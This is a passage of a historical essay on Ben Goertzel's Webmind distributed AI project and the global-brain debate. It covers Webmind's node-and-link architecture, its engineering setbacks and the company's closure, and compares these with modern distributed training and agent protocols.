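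Goertzel suspected that people might feel as free as before without being so, since human minds are very good at convincing themselves they are free. Their surroundings already influence them unconsciously, but fairly chaotically, whereas a well-organised intelligence could push them in a consistent direction. Heylighen replied that culture already does this. People rarely question the language they speak or most of what they believe, and a global brain could at least keep a record of the reasons for its suggestions. He had been questioning his own assumptions since he was 14 and was not afraid of becoming its slave.

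Goertzel pointed out that Heylighen had grown up before the global brain had much influence, and that a society it shaped more fully might produce fewer people who wanted to question it. He also noted that Google would not explain its rankings because doing so would reveal trade secrets. Heylighen agreed that commercial secrecy was a major obstacle and that it made self-serving manipulation hard to detect.

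This concession matters because people can examine the reasons for a suggestion only if they are allowed to see them. Heylighen's FAQ raises another difficulty. He writes that people may stay outside the global brain, but that those who join will gain such an advantage that the others "will have to imitate them". It is hard to call joining under that kind of pressure a free choice.

### How outsiders judged the idea

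Reschke's 2005 review of Goertzel's book was very favourable. He considered Goertzel's formal treatment of emergence much better than his own published attempt, although he thought Goertzel's treatment blurred the difference between two kinds of emergence. He called the book's neglect of evolution its only weakness, and particularly wanted to know what would happen when separately built software "brains" merged, since the consequences could be far-reaching. Edmonds had also approached the subject through evolution, but Reschke thought evolution could improve Goertzel's design and did not see it as a reason to give up on designing.

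KurzweilAI's *Artificial Intelligence in the World Wide Web*, published in March 2001 before Goertzel's book came out, is more sceptical about AI on the Web. It does not discuss Goertzel, but it challenges his argument from scale by claiming that computing power is an overrated requirement. The supercomputers of the time already had about as much computing power as a fly's nervous system, yet nobody could write software that recognised objects or controlled flight as well as a fly does. According to the essay, AI lacked good software and, above all, the data to train it.

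The essay promotes the Open Mind Initiative as one way to get that data. Ordinary Web users would answer simple questions to teach computers common sense, such as the fact that a mother is always older than her biological son. The company Cycorp had already spent nearly 350 person-years entering such facts by hand. The essay ends with "guarded optimism" because hundreds of millions of people wanted better ways to search the Web and would pay for them.

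The essay's emphasis on data was right, and it is closer to Heylighen's position than to Goertzel's. But the essay claims that common-sense knowledge did not exist on the Web and that volunteers would have to supply it. Language models have since learned a great deal of it from ordinary web pages.

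## How Webmind was built as a network, and what the attempt showed

While the global brain's supporters argued, Goertzel's team was writing software. Webmind ran as a network of small programs on several computers. This design suited Goertzel's goal of an Internet mind, but he could have arrived at much the same one without that goal, because his theory treated every mind as a network and he had already run out of memory on a single computer.

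### Why Webmind was a network

Goertzel had already published much of the psynet model by 1994, when he wrote a small prototype in Haskell, an elegant but very inefficient programming language. He recalls in his essay on the bankruptcy that just about all the prototype did was make the computer run out of memory. He then discovered the Internet and began to think of its computers as neurons in a global brain.

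In the 1999 draft, Goertzel gives a different reason for a failure in 1994, presumably of the same prototype. He had tried to start with a "primordial soup" of agents that transformed one another, hoping a mind would evolve from it. This was far too slow on the available computers, but he also came to think it was wrong in principle, because one process had to do the work of evolution, growth before birth and learning. More memory would not have fixed this second problem. He concluded that engineers had to build in more of the structure, as a baby's brain has some structure at birth.

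*Webmind's Digital Environment*, an unpublished manuscript by Ben Goertzel and his father Ted, describes the hardware Ben considered before the Internet. He first imagined a biological computer that would grow its own memory, but this was decades away. At the University of Nevada he tried a Cray supercomputer, whose processors all had to do the same thing at the same time. In Australia he got access to a Connection Machine, whose processors could work independently, but it was awkward to program and not much faster than a network of workstations. Meanwhile, networks of ordinary PCs were overtaking machines that cost millions of dollars.

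Goertzel would apparently have been happy to build a mind on one supercomputer if a suitable one had existed. Webmind ran on many machines because affordable computing power was scarce, but that doesn't explain why the machines had to be on the Internet, since a roomful of PCs would have been enough.

Goertzel's essay on global Web intelligence is the best evidence that the global brain mattered from the start. He wrote it before the company existed, so he could not have adjusted it to fit later events, and it already describes "WebMind" as a design for making the whole Web intelligent. His 2001 account agrees. He had reasons to stress the vision both times, since he was promoting a prototype in the essay and looking for new funding in 2001. But he described the vision before he had any investors, so he is unlikely to have added it for them.

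Goertzel's vision of an Internet mind gave him his goal and made the Internet the environment for his software. It also explains the parts of the design that let one Webmind interact with another. The psynet model and the hardware he could afford shaped Webmind's inner workings much more than the vision did.

### Nodes, links and wanderers

Goertzel devotes a chapter of the 1999 draft to Webmind's architecture, although he leaves out the details the company wanted to keep secret. The basic unit was the *node*, a lasting agent that stood for a text, a set of numbers, a word or a concept. Each node kept tables of *links* to related nodes. A similarity link joined two things that resembled each other, and an inheritance link joined a thing to its category, such as "big cat" to "cat". Webmind formed categories from groups of similar nodes, then looked for similarities among the categories. Goertzel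 hoped this would make the psynet model's hierarchy and its web of associations fit together.

Webmind created most of its links itself, so programmers did not have to write them. A busy node sent out small mobile agents called *wanderers*, which moved from node to node, partly at random, and concentrated on the regions with the most relevant material. When a wanderer found a related node, it created a link. If it found a pattern in two nodes together that neither had alone, it could create a new node for the pattern.

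Attention spreads along the links, much like activation in Heylighen and Bollen's learning Web. Nodes with a lot of attention get more processor time, so they can do more work and build more links. Webmind gradually forgets the least important nodes and links. Other agents derive new links from existing ones by reasoning. For example, if Webmind has learned what "big" means in financial data, it can make some sense of a "big upheaval" in the Japanese government, of which it has no direct experience.

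To spread Webmind over several computers, the designers divided its nodes into groups called *pods*. Each pod ran on one processor, and a manager program passed its messages to other pods, including those on other machines. Nodes could also move to another machine when that was more efficient. The system could tolerate losing some of the attention that passed between machines, but not an answer on its way to a user.

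### One question, two Webminds

In an invented example, a programmer at a bank asks the bank's Webmind whether Java is reliable enough for a trading system. The language agents turn the question into nodes and links, and Webmind creates a query node for it. Webmind also has a node for this user, which helps it work out that "Java" means the programming language, not the island.

The query node enters the network much like a new document. Category nodes guide it to a suitable place, perhaps near other texts on computing, and it sends out wanderers that link it to relevant material. Attention then spreads from the query node along these links, through pods on any of the bank's machines. After a while, Webmind collects the nodes this query has activated most and returns them as the answer. It keeps the activity from each query separate so it can work on hundreds of questions at once.

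If the bank has little information about Java, its Webmind can look elsewhere. It keeps a "friend node" for each other Webmind it knows, and uses these nodes to decide which one to ask. Suppose it chooses one at a software company. It can send the question just as a human user would, or send an agent to visit the other system and gather information. If it sends the question, the second Webmind creates its own query node, goes through the same steps on its own machines and sends back an answer.

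The bank's Webmind then has to measure how good its answer was, because Goertzel gave the software the basic goal of answering questions well, much as people have basic drives for food and sex. It can ask the programmer directly or count how often the programmer has to rephrase the question.

### The intranet as an individual

The two Webminds in this example exchange a question and an answer, but they never think about the question together. Attention spreads between machines at the bank, but not between the bank and the software company. Goertzel had to accept this because the Internet of 1999 was too slow for anything closer. He therefore matched the hardware to levels of mind:

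| Hardware | Role in the 1999 design | How its parts work together |
|---|---|---|
| One machine | Part of an individual | Pods exchange messages inside the computer |
| Intranet | An individual mind | Attention and nodes move between machines over fast cable |
| Internet | A society of minds | Webminds exchange questions, answers and visiting agents over slow links |

The 1999 design is a large retreat from the essay's MindSites, where Web pages and the patterns among them were themselves the agents of one mind. In the new design, a page on the public Web stays passive. A Webmind inside some organisation reads the page and creates a node to represent it, and the thinking happens inside that Webmind.

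The retreat also affects the global brain. Goertzel had insisted that a Web with many intelligent agents on it would not necessarily be a mind, and a society of Webminds looks rather like such a Web. But he had also written in the essay that the distinction between a society and a mind is "somewhat fuzzy" for Web intelligence, so a society of Webminds might still count as a mind.

He saw the arrangement as temporary. He expected a single Webmind to be able to span the world once the Internet was as fast as the Ethernet cables that connected office computers in 1999. Many home connections now carry more data per second than those office networks did, so the Internet has arguably reached that speed. But he overlooked delay, which engineers can't reduce nearly as much. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, and New York is almost 19,000 kilometres from Perth,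 so a message between them takes at least 90 milliseconds, but can take under one in an office. A train of thought that crossed between the two cities 100 times would spend at least nine seconds travelling, compared with a tenth of a second or less in an office. Even today, a worldwide Webmind would therefore have to do most of its thinking locally.

### Webworld and a language for agents

The 1999 design suits the draft's vision of an AI spread across company networks, with each intranet as one Webmind. The home computers that Goertzel added in the book fit the design less well, since they had little spare memory and usually a slow telephone connection.

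Webworld, the platform Goertzel added in the book, would have given such machines more suitable work. Goertzel and Bugaj (2002) describe it in *Webworld* as a home for artificial life, meaning programs that move around, act independently and interact, but cannot reason in complex ways or communicate well in language. They compare the goal to an artificial animal rather than an artificial person. Such simple agents can do useful work on a small computer without constant contact with the rest of a mind.

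A mixed population of Webminds, simple agents and other companies' programs would need a common language. Two Webminds could exchange nodes directly because they shared an internal design, but a program built differently could not interpret them. The draft ends with a proposal for an agent interaction protocol, which Goertzel considered practical infrastructure for a global brain. According to Reschke's review of Goertzel's work, by the time of the book there was one language for knowledge and another for actions, and an appendix specified a language called KNOW.

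*The Webmind AI Engine* (Goertzel, 2001) lists six goals for the first full version, including communicating with other Webminds in KNOW. Goertzel also wanted the software to write up its discoveries in KNOW or simple English. Most of the other goals, such as conversing with people, learning their preferences and predicting economic data, were goals for a single capable program. So the global brain was still part of the plan, but most of the immediate work was on the individual mind.

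### What the team learned by building it

Goertzel started writing Webmind in Java in April 1997, and his college friend Ken Silverman took over most of the programming that September. Java made it easy to connect programs over a network and to run them on different kinds of computer. In the company's own tests, it was slower by a factor of 2.5 than C++, the main alternative, but Goertzel accepted this because he expected the gap to shrink.

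The early version soon found useful correlations between the news and the financial markets, but it also revealed two problems. First, making the software work well across many machines would be a very big job in itself. Goertzel thought the team could do it, and had to if AI was going to seed a global brain, but the work was more tedious than he had expected. Second, a really intelligent system would need billions of agents rather than a small collection.

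In 1999 the team therefore began to shift effort from the framework connecting the agents to the agents themselves. It built separate modules for reasoning, language, evolutionary learning, and feelings and goals, which were meant to help one another. Agents resembling a neural network would find loose associations to guide the reasoning agents, and a process like evolution would propose new concepts for the reasoning agents to assess. Goertzel saw this as a change of emphasis within the psynet model. The change also showed how much the model had left open, since choosing and building the right agents turned out to be a large part of the work.

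The growing complexity strained the code so much that the team had to rewrite the core from scratch. Goertzel gave this job to the company's Brazilian programmers, led by Cassio Pennachin, who had joined in 1998 as a 21-year-old student after offering to work for a month without pay. They worked on the new version with the longer-serving American staff from autumn 1999 to early 2000.

Language was the hardest problem. The team had hoped that Webmind would learn it by finding patterns in texts, but this did not work very well, so they added rules written by linguists. Later they planned to teach a "Baby Webmind" through experience in a simple world of files and folders. It might understand "moving to a new house" by analogy with moving a file between folders. The company closed before they got this working. Language models later succeeded with text alone, but they used a different method and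 far more text and computing power.

At the start of 2001 the team finished version 0.5, the first to combine all the modules. It had millions of nodes and billions of links and ran across many machines, but it was hundreds of times too slow for anyone to teach it seriously. A lesson that should take one minute would have lasted more than three hours. The software also had hundreds of settings that affected one another. Finding good values required many experiments, and the system was too slow to run them.

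One of the Brazilian engineers then rewrote the most important parts of the thinking process in about 5,000 lines of C, a language that gives programmers closer control over the machine. The whole system had taken more than 750,000 lines of Java, most of which was still useful for jobs such as balancing the work among machines. If the speed gap between the languages was anything like the 2.5 times that the company had measured, switching to C could not solve the speed problem. Goertzel was relying mainly on changes to the design, which he expected to make the system several orders of magnitude faster. The company closed before he could show that these changes made Webmind intelligent.

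Customers got only pieces of the engine, combined with other software, in the Market Predictor and the Classification System, which sorted documents into categories. The team found one way around the engine's slowness, called "rule exportation". The full engine would work out relationships between words and concepts in advance, and a small, fast product would then use the results like a very good thesaurus.

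The closure of Webmind Inc. does not refute the vision, because the company never tested it. Customers were not running full Webminds on their intranets, so no society of Webminds could form, let alone a global mind. Companies can also fail for reasons unrelated to their theories, and this one lost its funding in a collapsing market. But the engineering record does count against Goertzel's confidence. He had promised a public prototype for mid-1997, he thought in 1999 that real intelligence was very close, and in April 2001 he needed 18 to 24 more months. He described the engine as three-quarters finished, but nobody could know how much work was left until the software had learned something substantial.

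### Slow links and common languages today

The most important technical assumption in the 1999 design was that the Internet was too slow to join distant machines into one mind. Engineers who train language models face a similar problem. In ordinary training, many processors work on copies of the same model and must combine their changes after every step. If a model has 10 billion adjustable numbers, stored at four bytes each, one set of changes is 40 gigabytes. Sending that over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than five minutes, and training requires many thousands of steps.

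In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model of this size, INTELLECT-1, on machines spread over three continents. Each site worked alone for 100 steps before sharing its changes, which it compressed to a quarter of their size. Together, these two measures cut the traffic by a factor of 400. The processors still spent between 83% and 96% of their time computing, depending on how far apart they were. So distance didn't slow training much, at least for a model of this size.

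But the model was small for its time. Meta's Llama 3.1, also from 2024, has about 40 times as many adjustable numbers and was trained on about 15 times as much text, so its training took roughly 600 times as much computation. In 2025 Prime Intellect used scattered machines to further train a larger model, with 32 billion adjustable numbers. This later stage of training suits slow connections better because the machines spend much of their time generating answers separately.

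These results partly support Goertzel's original hope, since computers far apart can train one model together. But they do so by communicating rarely, whereas attention in a Webmind was supposed to flow constantly. After training, people usually run the finished model in one place rather than across the Internet.

The common language has become more practical. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to data and tools, and in April 2025 Google announced Agent2Agent, which lets agents from different companies give one another tasks. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 such protocols and sorts their functions into three layers: delivering messages reliably, giving them a standard structure, and making sure both sides understand them the same way. KNOW was an attempt at the second and third. Today's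 agents have an advantage over Goertzel's because they can put ordinary English inside a standard message. But English is ambiguous, so two agents can follow the same protocol and still misunderstand each other.

### Hyperon and SingularityNET

Goertzel has continued to work on both halves of the 1999 design. In 2024 his group released an early version of Hyperon, an open-source AI framework that descends from Webmind through two other projects, Novamente and OpenCog. Like Webmind, Hyperon stores knowledge as a network of nodes and links, which developers can spread over several machines. Programs written in its language, MeTTa, are part of the same network and can rewrite one another, much as the "magicians" of the psynet model were meant to do.

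SingularityNET, which Goertzel co-founded in 2017, is closer to the society of Webminds. It is a marketplace where developers offer AI services to people and to other programs, and a blockchain handles payment. In 2024 it formed the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance with two similar projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, but Ocean Protocol left in October 2025. Neither Hyperon nor SingularityNET has produced a system that competes with the leading language models. The marketplace also has the same limitation that Goertzel accepted in 1999, because its programs exchange requests and results but do not share a train of thought.
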